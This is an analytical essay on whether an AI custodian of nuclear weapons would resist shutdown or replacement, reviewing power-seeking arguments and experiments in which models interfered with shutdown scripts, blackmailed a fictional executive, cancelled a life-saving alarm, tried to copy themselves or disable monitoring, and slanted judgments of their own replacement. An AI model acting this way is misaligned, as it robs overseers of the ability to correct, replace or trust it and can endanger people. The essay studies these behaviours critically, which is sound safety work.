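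Having a goal usually gives an AI a reason to stay in operation, since a dead agent has no options, but Gallow gives a counterexample. An agent called Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game is limited to ten rounds, she has eleven plans, because she can stop before any of the ten rounds or never stop. Ten of these plans begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia were equally likely to adopt any plan, she would very probably risk her life at once.

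The best reply to Gallow is that nobody picks an AI's desires at random. The makers of a coffee robot try to give it a goal about coffee. If they succeed, and the robot doesn't care how the coffee gets there, a shutdown will set back its goal and the odds are no longer even. Gallow grants that training a system for a task probably makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the point aside to examine the more general thesis. His distinction between what is useful and what is worth pursuing still holds for the robot, because it doesn't depend on random desires. That distinction is why the AI in the worked example has to weigh its 0.27 gain against what it would give up to get it.

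How far an AI would go to stay in operation also depends on what it would have to sacrifice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, because a state may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might similarly care enough about staying on to argue with its operators, but not enough to threaten them.

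### What counting goals leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) accepts the theorem's mathematics but disputes its relevance to real AI systems. One of his examples shows how much the theorem's implications depend on the way states are counted. In it, the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move around Dreamland but never leave. If the fork had 97 dream states in place of shutdown, and the same three rooms, the best end state would be in Dreamland 97 times out of 100. The reasoning used to predict that the machine would avoid shutdown would then imply that it would choose Dreamland.

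Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all similar and value them about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original count doesn't prove much either. Or they could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to stop a dangerous AI from doing harm.

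A sensible machine would surely treat the dream states alike, since a coffee robot delivers no coffee in any of them. This answer gives up most of what the theorem was supposed to add, but it leaves Russell's simpler argument intact. The robot has a reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland because it would deliver no coffee in either, and showing this doesn't require counting reward functions. The theorem is useful mainly when people know nothing about an AI's goals, but a government that installed a custodian would know at least what it had tried to build.

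Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models have no morals. A person who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the true moral values of these acts would favour something other than helping, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to attack her. This is a good objection to predicting behaviour by counting, but it doesn't show that an AI's morals would be good enough to stop it resisting. In the worked example, a scruple against resisting prevents resistance only if it outweighs the 0.27 gain, and it would have to be stronger if the AI had a stronger reason to stay on.

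His broadest objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. He is answering people who think AI systems might permanently disempower humanity, and he is right that an AI would need to take many more steps to do that. An AI custodian of nuclear weapons needs far fewer, because it already has the weapons and only has to refuse to hand them over.

### Would a rational AI protect its goals?

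Omohundro and Bostrom also expected a rational AI to protect its *goals*. This matters for a custodian because its operators might want to retrain it without switching it off. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an AI to protect its goals. On their account, an agent is irrational, in the relevant sense, if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Once it has dropped the goal, it can no longer be irrational in this way for failing to pursue it.

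In one of their examples, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She didn't fail at the goal on either day, because nobody offered her cake on Monday after she went to bed, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal.

A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with another of the paper's characters, Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest and never finish unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is necessary to get one.

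The critic seems to be right about goals like Marian's, which are about how the world turns out. If she wants the wall to be blue on Wednesday, a blue wall on Wednesday satisfies that goal whether or not she still cares about it by then. Southan replies in the discussion that an agent could foresee losing its goal and therefore regard later failures as irrelevant. Such an agent is possible, but its goal is different from Marian's.

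The discussion distinguishes two kinds of agent, both of which add up the value of every future state. The first uses the standard it holds today, so it has a reason to keep that standard. The second values each state by whatever standard it will hold at the time. This agent has no objection to retraining, but it has an incentive to give itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy, because it could then score perfectly.

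Which of these an AI will be depends on how its developers build and train it, and rationality alone doesn't determine it. Southan describes the paper's target as narrow and grants that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons. He also finds it plausible that AI systems will judge the future by today's standard, since people roughly do.

The timing problem does even less to undermine the argument for survival. A novelist who wants to finish a book has a practical reason to look before crossing the road, even though she would no longer have that goal if she were killed. Likewise, an AI would have no goals to fail at after shutdown, but that doesn't mean it has no reason to avoid being shut down.

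### Short tasks

Many goals give an AI almost no reason to survive because it can achieve them so quickly. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources, improving its own mind, or protecting itself from an unlikely shutdown would only delay the milk.

The size of the gain in the worked example depended on a 30% chance of shutdown before the task was finished. If the operators have a 30% chance of switching an AI off during a year, they have about a three-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given five minutes. For a five-minute task, almost any effort to prevent a shutdown would therefore outweigh the gain.

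Bostrom replies that an AI may be unsure it has finished even a task with a clear end. An AI that has made exactly a million paperclips can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it has a reason to stay on and count again. This is true, but the reason is very weak. If another count raised its confidence from 0.999 to 0.9999, it would gain only 0.0009. A gain that small could lead an AI to resist shutdown only if resisting had almost no downside for it.

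An AI that does many short tasks doesn't necessarily have a long-term goal. A language model that drafts one memo and then another has no reason, while writing the first, to stay in operation for the second, unless training has given it a goal that covers both. A system that has to run an office for a year does have such a goal, so the argument that a goal gives an AI a reason to stay in operation applies to it with more force.

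### A duty without an end date

Unlike fetching milk, guarding weapons is a job that is never finished. It also fits the theorem's focus on long-run reward better than most tasks do. If there is a 10% chance each year that the government will switch a custodian off, the chance that it will do so within 20 years is 88%. The length of the job therefore gives the custodian more reason to resist being switched off.

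But governments don't normally switch off a guard and leave the missiles unattended. The coffee example assumed that nobody else would fetch the coffee. With a successor, the gain from preventing shutdown becomes

*gain = s × (p − r)*

where *s* is the chance of shutdown, *p* is the chance that the duty goes well if the present custodian stays, and *r* is the chance that it goes well after a shutdown. With *s* = 0.88 and *p* = 0.9, the results are:

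| What follows the shutdown | *r* | Gain from preventing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody takes over | 0 | 0.79 |
| A poor successor | 0.6 | 0.26 |
| A slightly worse successor | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| An equally good successor | 0.9 | 0 |
| A better successor | 0.95 | −0.04 |

If a successor would do the job equally well, the custodian has no instrumental reason to resist replacement, however long the duty lasts. If the successor would do it better, a custodian that cared only about the safety of the missiles would want to be replaced. The longer the duty lasts, the more the difference between the two custodians matters, whichever is better. A government that wants a custodian to step down willingly can therefore take the simple precaution of having a good successor ready and letting the custodian check this for itself.

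The custodian has to act on its own estimate of *r*, which could be wrong. It has years of evidence about its own performance and perhaps none about the new system's, so it might reasonably think the new system is riskier. That would give it a reason to resist replacement, though only a weak one if the difference in risk is small. If the changeover would leave the missiles unguarded for an hour, the custodian also has a reason to delay its shutdown until the new system is working. Its commanders might welcome that delay, but they would be less happy if the custodian kept finding new faults in its replacement.

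The value of *r* also depends on how the goal is worded. A successor can achieve the goal that the missiles stay secure, but not the goal that *this system* keeps them secure, so for the second goal *r* is 0 however good the replacement is. Operators can easily create the second kind of goal without noticing, because they usually address a language model as "you". A model told "you are responsible for these missiles" could think the responsibility belongs to it in particular or to whoever holds the post.

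Guarding also differs from most work because some attempts to switch off the guard are attacks. An enemy planning a first strike would want to disable the custodian first, so the custodian's designers would want it to resist a shutdown ordered by an intruder. A coffee robot can treat every shutdown the same way, but a custodian has to decide which orders are genuine. If it is trained to be suspicious, it will sometimes mistake a real order for a false one and resist it, even if it has no interest in its own survival.

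Finally, a successor helps only if it will serve the same goal. If the government decides to dismantle the missiles, *r* is close to 0 for a custodian whose goal is to keep them ready for use, and its reason to resist is about as strong as it can be. A custodian whose goal is to carry out the government's decisions about the missiles would serve that goal by helping to dismantle them.

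## Could training leave an AI with a wish to survive?

Training can leave an AI with a tendency to protect itself. In 2026 two researchers deliberately trained one into a small language model with fewer than 1,400 short examples, and the AI company Anthropic reported training most of a similar tendency out of its own models. It is much less clear how often ordinary training produces such a tendency by accident. Some well-known scientists think there is little to worry about, because wanting to live is a product of evolution and AI systems didn't evolve.

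### The argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our history. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured the ones that stayed alive and reproduced. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

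The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues this at greater length in an essay for Human Progress on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks audiences accept HAL's fear of death because, until recently, every goal-directed agent they knew of had evolved. An animal's goals apply in all situations, and it must stay alive to achieve nearly all of them. A chess program's goal covers one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists when someone unplugs it just before checkmate. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry suggests that the confusion comes partly from using the word "goal" for both animals and programs.

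A reader of the Human Progress newsletter objected that a machine learning about the world without constant supervision would have to protect itself, or it would break. Boudry answered with the example of a drone whose only instruction is to find its target and blow itself up. This example shows that not every capable agent wants to survive. But the drone's makers would presumably want it to dodge gunfire on the way, so it could have an instrumental motive to survive until it reached its target.

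Part of the argument is about dominance rather than survival. Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who jokes that women are an advanced intelligence with no urge to be conquistadors. But elephants and women still want to live, as Boudry concedes about women in a footnote.

The argument's larger gap is that it rules out only evolution as a source of a survival drive. Parrots didn't evolve to speak English, but some do because they live with people who speak it. Language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve a survival drive, and developers then train the models further for purposes of their own.

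Boudry advises developers to make every goal conditional and temporary, so that the AI pursues it only while running and always subject to new instructions. They could also set the reward to zero whenever the AI resists shutdown. This is a sensible aim, but reward only shapes a system during training, as Turner's criticism of his own theorem showed. A penalty for resistance applies only to resistance that the scoring program detects during training, so it can't guarantee what the system will do in a bunker ten years later.

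### Is it only role-play?

Boudry has a separate explanation for experiments in which AI systems seem to resist being shut down. In the best known, a model reads a company's email and threatens to expose an executive's affair unless he cancels its replacement. Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story, since every detail of the set-up pointed towards blackmail and sympathetic colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to be executed. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like one, just as it would write romance in a romance novel. Futurism's *Drive to Survive*, which reports the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's fears about such behaviour, also attributes it mostly to patterns in the training data.

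This is probably a fair description of much of what happened, but it isn't very reassuring about weapons, because a missile does the same damage even if the AI that launches it is playing a role. Boudry partly agrees, since he thinks a model that can slip into a deceptive role is too unpredictable to have unrestricted access to anyone's email or bank account.

If the role-play interpretation is right, the behaviour should depend on the scene. A model that schemes in a corporate thriller might accept shutdown when its task is sorting invoices. But a computer that guards nuclear missiles and discovers that its operators want to disconnect it is in one of the most familiar scenes in science fiction. An air force could avoid melodramatic wording, but the job would still resemble that scene.

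### Learning from stories

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. To predict what a character will do, the model has to learn how such characters usually behave, so it could learn to imitate their motive to survive. Developers then train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. If this training doesn't cover some situation, the model may fall back on what it learned from the original text.

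In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that this is mostly why Anthropic's Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Nearly all of the models' safety training consisted of conversations, whereas the blackmail test had them act on their own with tools. In a related test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude, although it still misbehaved often under its own name. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

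To test the explanation, Kutasov and colleagues took models that had been trained only to predict text and trained them further on documents written by other language models. Some of the documents discussed Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's account of the values it wants Claude to have, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers then gave the models a short course of ordinary chat training. With a large set of these documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

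Many of the stories described an AI staying composed through an awkward conversation, and narrated what the character was thinking. They weren't about blackmail or anything like it. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

Anthropic went further in public, blaming the blackmail primarily on internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). The experiments don't establish this, because good stories could fix a problem that bad stories didn't create. A direct test would train one model with the stories about murderous computers and another without them. Kutasov and colleagues didn't do this, and they are also unsure which feature of their own stories helped. They do have good evidence for the weaker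 claim that the text about AI that a model is trained on affects how it acts when someone plans to replace it.

A model's stated reasons don't show where the behaviour came from either. In one transcript, the model reasons that its primary goal is to serve American interests and that decommissioning would stop it from doing so. It might have worked out this instrumental argument for survival on the spot, or it might have been repeating it, since people have published the argument on the internet for years.

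### Reward for getting past obstacles

After a model has learned from text, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. According to Chin, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for shutdown resistance, has suggested that this training may explain some of the resistance. On mathematics and coding tasks, the score depends mainly on the final answer, so a model may learn to work around obstacles, including its instructions.

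Suppose a coding model finds that a script will stop its program after one minute, and that it can finish the task by editing the script. If the scoring program checks only the answer, training rewards the edit. After enough cases like this, the model might treat a script that shuts down the model itself as another obstacle to finishing its task.

This habit would be different from a wish to survive. It would probably appear only while a task is unfinished, and apply to any obstacle to the task, whether a locked file or an off switch. For most systems, this limits how long the habit lasts, but guarding weapons is a task that never finishes, so the habit could persist indefinitely.

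Developers can't just stop rewarding persistence because, as Chin observes, an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects. Armed forces would want even more persistence than most customers do, because a system that transmits launch orders has to keep trying after an attack has destroyed half of its communication links. To meet the "always" half of the always/never standard, developers would have to reward the system for overcoming obstacles, and it would have to learn not to treat a genuine order to stand down as one of them.

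There is little evidence for this route. Palisade proposed the explanation after seeing the behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues offer some evidence against it. They concluded that badly chosen rewards were mostly not the cause of Claude's blackmail. When they applied reinforcement learning to a small Claude model, its behaviour improved a little, and versions that started out behaving better than others continued to do so.

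However, Kutasov and colleagues used only training tasks that targeted harmlessness, which they chose as the most likely to improve behaviour. The result is decent evidence that safety training didn't cause the blackmail, but it hardly tests whether rewards for mathematics and coding did. They also say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. Blackmailing an executive may also have a different cause from disabling a script, so both explanations could be right.

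### Selection by developers and users

Boudry makes an exception to his argument for AI systems that go through natural selection, which he would expect to become selfish. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition between companies is already putting AI systems through this process. Developers produce many versions of a system, discard most of them and build on the ones that do well. Users choose among the finished products. Any trait that makes people keep a version could spread, even if nobody asked for it.

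For example, a company might test two office assistants. When a customer wants to cancel, one says goodbye politely, and the other mentions how much it knows about the customer's unfinished projects. The second assistant would probably keep more customers. If the company judged them only by renewals, it might base its next product on the assistant that argued for its own survival.

Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development is closer to the domestication of animals. Human breeders decide which systems "reproduce", and they favour friendly, obedient ones and, in chatbots, even flattering ones. This is a good reply for traits that breeders can see and don't want, but it works less well for traits that come along with something they do want. For example, dog breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe.

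Nobody seems to have measured this kind of selection among AI systems, so both sides argue from analogy. Selection would be much stronger among systems that copied themselves without human help. Boudry compares such systems to domestic animals that go feral, and thinks governments should probably ban them, because anything that survived millions of rounds of selection would resist being switched off. No air force would choose one of these as a custodian, so the more realistic worry is that a company selects versions of the underlying model that keep office customers, and a government then buys the result to guard weapons.

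### Training the wish in on purpose

In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) deliberately trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to value its own continuation. For the training data, they had a larger model, GPT-4.1, write three answers to each of 454 prompts, which ranged from "Are you alive?" to questions about an office's AI budget. They instructed GPT-4.1 to treat continued operation as a central value and to argue for it whenever shutdown came up, but also to be honest about the conflict of interest and accept that humans have the final say.

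De la Fuente and Conmy compared three versions of the 1,362 answers: GPT-4.1's original drafts, rewrites in which GPT-4.1 stated the reasons for continuing more explicitly, and "stripped" answers that kept the practical advice but removed the model's personal stake. For example, when the question is whether the model wants to go on answering questions, the rewritten answer is that it does and that it strongly values continuity. The stripped answer is only that keeping the ability to answer questions is useful.

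They then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement, migration or lockout. Another AI model played the user for up to eight turns, then scored the conversation from 1 (the model complied) to 10 (it resisted persistently and strategically). They repeated the training three times for each version.

The rewritten answers produced the strongest self-preservation. In a follow-up that varied who did the rewriting, two sets of models averaged 7.6 and 7.7 on a scale where 5 to 7 meant clear attempts to delay or redirect a shutdown. In one scenario that scored 8, the model was a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident. The model didn't refuse or lie, but it kept recommending that the university leave it running.

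The result shows how little training it takes to produce the disposition in a small model. The researchers produced it deliberately, so the result doesn't show that it would arise by accident. The scenarios were conversations, so a model could score high by arguing hard, without ever touching an off switch. De la Fuente and Conmy point out that the comparison with the stripped answers is imperfect, because those answers still recommended keeping the system. The same AI wrote the scenarios, played the user and gave the scores, so the results depend heavily on how that AI interprets self-preservation.

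### Training it out, and keeping it out

De la Fuente and Conmy borrowed the idea of explaining reasons from Anthropic, which had used it for the opposite purpose. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations similar to those in their tests. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice, worked at least as well. Explaining the reasons for a behaviour therefore seems to help it spread to new situations, whether the behaviour is accepting shutdown or arguing against it.

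Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter public version of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, in which Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time. But a model can do well on a test without behaving as well in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed in the test after Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

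Chin notes that Anthropic has since found other bad behaviour in its models, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin concludes that the motive behind the blackmail will come back in other forms. That conclusion is too strong, since helping someone commit fraud doesn't look much like self-preservation. But Chin is right that getting rid of blackmail doesn't prove that the motive is gone.

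The improvement also has to last. In the tests by Kutasov and colleagues, it survived further training for harmlessness. De la Fuente and Conmy found that it was less durable in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which other researchers had trained to answer according to a philosophy of impermanence. That training had cut the model's average rate of "murder" and "exfiltration" in test scenarios from over 40% to about 10%. When De la Fuente and Conmy then trained the model on harmless general questions, it lost 88% of the improvement at the worst point. A version that had first been trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39%.

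Each of those figures comes from a single training run, so other runs might give different sizes. The figures also measure how much later training eroded good behaviour, and De la Fuente and Conmy don't report whether it would also erode the self-preservation they trained into the smaller model. Still, a government would expect to update a custodian many times. If teaching it to read a new radar format could undo its willingness to be replaced, the government would have to repeat its tests after every update.

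### What a more capable system would want

The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). If "will" means only a disposition to act, Harari is right, and LeCun is also right that intelligence doesn't automatically produce one. Whether a system has this disposition depends on how its developers train it. A government buying an AI custodian should therefore ask what its developers trained the model on and what they rewarded, as well as how it scored on tests.

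Neither the Anthropic nor the Qwen results are a good guide to a much more capable system. Anthropic ran most of its experiments on its small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Developers are also rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, so habits learned from rewards may come to matter more than habits learned from stories, which are the ones that stories about kind AIs remedy.

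The small Qwen model mostly repeated the kinds of argument in its examples, such as the loss of accumulated context. A more capable system could reason further and find arguments for staying in operation that its developers never considered, or notice that a good successor makes its own survival unnecessary. It would also be better at recognising a test and working out which answer the testers wanted, so a perfect score would be less informative. Anthropic acknowledges that its present methods can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

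## Do today's AI systems act to avoid being shut down?

In tests, some language models have disabled the program that was about to switch them off, blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them, and cancelled an alarm that would have saved his life. In most of these tests, though, the model had unfinished work or conflicting instructions. The newest models nearly always stop if they can check that the order to stop is genuine.

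In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of dangerous tendencies in AI systems. They called the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious weaknesses. This rating does not mean that the risk is small. The review covers models only up to mid-2025.

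One reason the evidence is weak is that the same act can have several causes. Suppose a model disables its off switch:

- If it is protecting itself, it should also resist when it has no work left to do.
- If it is trying to finish a task, it should resist only until the task is done.
- If it can't tell which instruction matters most, it should stop resisting once someone makes that clear.
- If it is playing a role, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles a story.
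- If it suspects a test, its behaviour should change as the test becomes more realistic, though it could get better or worse.

More than one of these can be true at once, and no experiment so far rules out all but one.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research gave models a few arithmetic problems to solve on a sealed-off computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. A model could accept this and leave the work unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown program and carry on. In the first trials, Chin reports, OpenAI's o3 interfered in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions didn't tell it to allow the shutdown. When they did, it interfered in 7 of 100.

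Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the model was told to solve the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which took priority. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With a plain instruction to allow the shutdown, Gemini complied in 84% of 1,000 runs. When the researchers added that this instruction took precedence over all others, it complied every time, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same wording worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each.

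A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, an AI safety course provider, checked both results on o4-mini. With Palisade's instructions, the model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With DeepMind's wording, it never interfered in another 100 runs. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, but the wording clearly made a difference.

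In a simpler test, the most useful one for the question of survival, DeepMind's researchers moved the shutdown order to after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. They had no arithmetic left to finish by then, but a wish to survive for its own sake would have given them as much reason to resist as before. So these three models almost certainly had no strong wish of that kind, at least in this setting.

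It is harder to tell whether the model was confused or tended to put the task first. Clear wording may have removed a real uncertainty about what the user wanted. Or the model may still have recognized that a shutdown would keep it from finishing the task, but given the explicit order more weight. The difference would matter if the task became much more important than a few arithmetic problems.

Confusion is also a poor explanation for Grok 4's resistance. Palisade rewrote its instructions to say that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, this reduced resistance in most models, but Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. DeepMind tested its own wording only on Gemini and OpenAI models, so its result doesn't cover Grok 4, which resisted most. Palisade thinks the most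 likely cause is reinforcement learning that rewards finishing the task, which would explain Grok 4's behavior and the results of the tests where the work was already done.

Palisade did find one sign of a motive beyond completing the task. Chin reports that models resisted more when a message said they would never run again, even though the arithmetic was the same either way. But that message is also more dramatic, and in DeepMind's tests an even harsher threat made no difference once a single sentence made the order of priority clear. That sentence was enough to override any wish to survive those models may have had.

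According to BlueDot's account, the models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is a problem for anyone planning to use an AI as a custodian, because a government would naturally put such a rule in the system prompt.

### Blackmail and the locked server room

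The blackmail story that Boudry attributes to role-play comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models from several companies, each acting as an email agent at a fictional firm. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib reports that five leading models, each from a different company, blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of the runs.

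In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call for help. On average, the models cancelled it in about 60% of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94%, Claude Opus 4 in 65%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to custody of a weapon, because the AI controls a safety system and can kill someone with a single command.

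The threat of replacement clearly caused the blackmail, since no model blackmailed anyone when Anthropic removed the threat. But it isn't clear what the models were protecting. In one version, Anthropic gave the AI no particular goal and stated that its replacement had the same goals and performed better. An AI that wanted to survive only to achieve its goals should accept such a replacement, but the models still blackmailed at high rates.

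This is the best evidence from these experiments for a motive beyond finishing a task, but it isn't conclusive. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the claim about its successor's priorities "cannot be verified", and a model that doubts that claim has an instrumental reason to resist being replaced. It also wrote that self-preservation was critical, which could reflect a motive or just be something that fit the scenario. Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

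The blackmail tests can't rule out role-play, because each one kept the affair, the deadline and the executive who wouldn't listen. A better test would keep the threat but make the rest of the scenario ordinary. The researchers also removed most of the peaceful options. In some versions, emails showed that colleagues had already tried and failed to change the executive's mind. Salib accepts that many of the models would otherwise have tried persuasion first. A rate of 96% in tests where a model could either accept replacement or harm someone is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would blackmail its boss.

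Clear instructions worked less well in the blackmail test than in DeepMind's arithmetic test. Chin reports that telling the models not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the bad behaviour but did not eliminate it. Training has since worked better, and Anthropic's newer models no longer blackmail anyone in the test.

Models can also behave very differently depending on how strongly their instructions are worded. Chin describes tests of OpenAI's o1 that Apollo Research published in December 2024. Apollo gave o1 a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself in about 2% of runs and to disable a system that monitored it in about 5%. Without the strong wording, it tried to disable monitoring in less than 1% of runs. Apollo was testing whether o1 *could* do such things, so these rates aren't estimates of how often it would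 do them in normal use.

### Asking a model to judge its own replacement

A government might ask a custodian whether a newer system should take over, since the custodian would know the job better than anyone. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer this kind of question fairly. It used 1,000 scenarios with test scores for an installed system and a candidate to replace it. The candidate's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate.

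A fair judge should give the same answer whether it plays the old system or the new one, either recommending the upgrade or deciding that such a small improvement isn't worth switching for. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model kept the old system when it played the old system, but recommended the new one when it played the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2, but only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

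The models were most inconsistent when the improvement was under two percentage points and either decision was defensible. They invented switching costs and risks that the scenario didn't mention when they played the installed system, but dismissed the same costs as trivial when they played the candidate.

This design largely rules out task completion as an explanation, since the model has no unfinished job, but role-play remains possible. A language model that reads "you are the deployed system" may argue for that system as a lawyer argues for a client, without caring who wins. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this with a neutral version, in which the model compares two systems without being either one. The model's decisions mostly matched the neutral ones when it was cast as the candidate, but often differed when it was cast as the installed system. So most of the bias came from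 refusing to be replaced, whereas a model that simply argued for its own side should have been about equally biased in both roles. Role-play could still explain the difference, though, because stories about machines facing replacement are more familiar than stories about machines applying for jobs.

An explicit order to accept replacement reduced the rate from 76.6% to 32.1% for one Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 3.2% for a version of the same model that reasons at length before answering. If confusion about priorities were the whole explanation, the order should have brought both rates close to zero.

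Telling the Qwen models that the successor was a fine-tuned version of the old model also reduced the rate, while calling it a competitor raised it slightly. When the trials used real model names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its successor in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. This looks more like loyalty to a family of models than attachment to one running copy. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether it comes from deliberate training or from text about product lines in the models' training data.

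Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted nearly every proposed replacement at least half the time, including models with worse scores than its own. Its 3.5% may therefore reflect deference more than good judgement. A custodian like this would step down without trouble but would also recommend handing the missiles to a worse system.

In another version, the installed system was a known security risk that sometimes produced malicious code. Six models still put their own role first in 31% to 78% of these scenarios. The models only made recommendations, so the study doesn't show that any of them would resist if people ignored the advice. But at the lowest level of custody, an AI only advises, so it can do harm only through slanted recommendations. A government that asked such a system whether to keep it would get a misleading answer.

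### Playing a part, or having a trait

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues for treating all such behaviour as performance, because models imitate the characters in their training text. It notes an experiment in which some kinds of training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often, but argues that even then, people shouldn't take the desire literally.

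*Survive at All Costs* (2026) put an AI agent in charge of a company's financial records and then threatened the agent's survival. It also measured self-preservation as a trait, using a persona vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a personality characteristic. The trait was related to how the models misbehaved under threat, and adjusting the vector changed the misbehaviour.

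Confusion about instructions wouldn't predict this, so the result suggests that models have something like a general disposition. But the same internal pattern could occur in a model that has this disposition and in one playing a character who has it, so the result doesn't show which is the case. The difference may not matter much for a custodian, since a government could monitor or weaken the pattern without knowing which kind of model it had.

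*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), found that AI systems also acted to keep other AI systems from being shut down, which a wish for their own survival doesn't explain. They did so more when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating how humans protect friends and strangers, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

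Imitation seems the simplest explanation for an AI protecting another AI from shutdown, because people in stories often risk themselves for others. This behaviour would be a serious problem for a government that used one AI to supervise another, since the supervisor might not report a custodian that was about to lose its post.

### Orders that an agent can check

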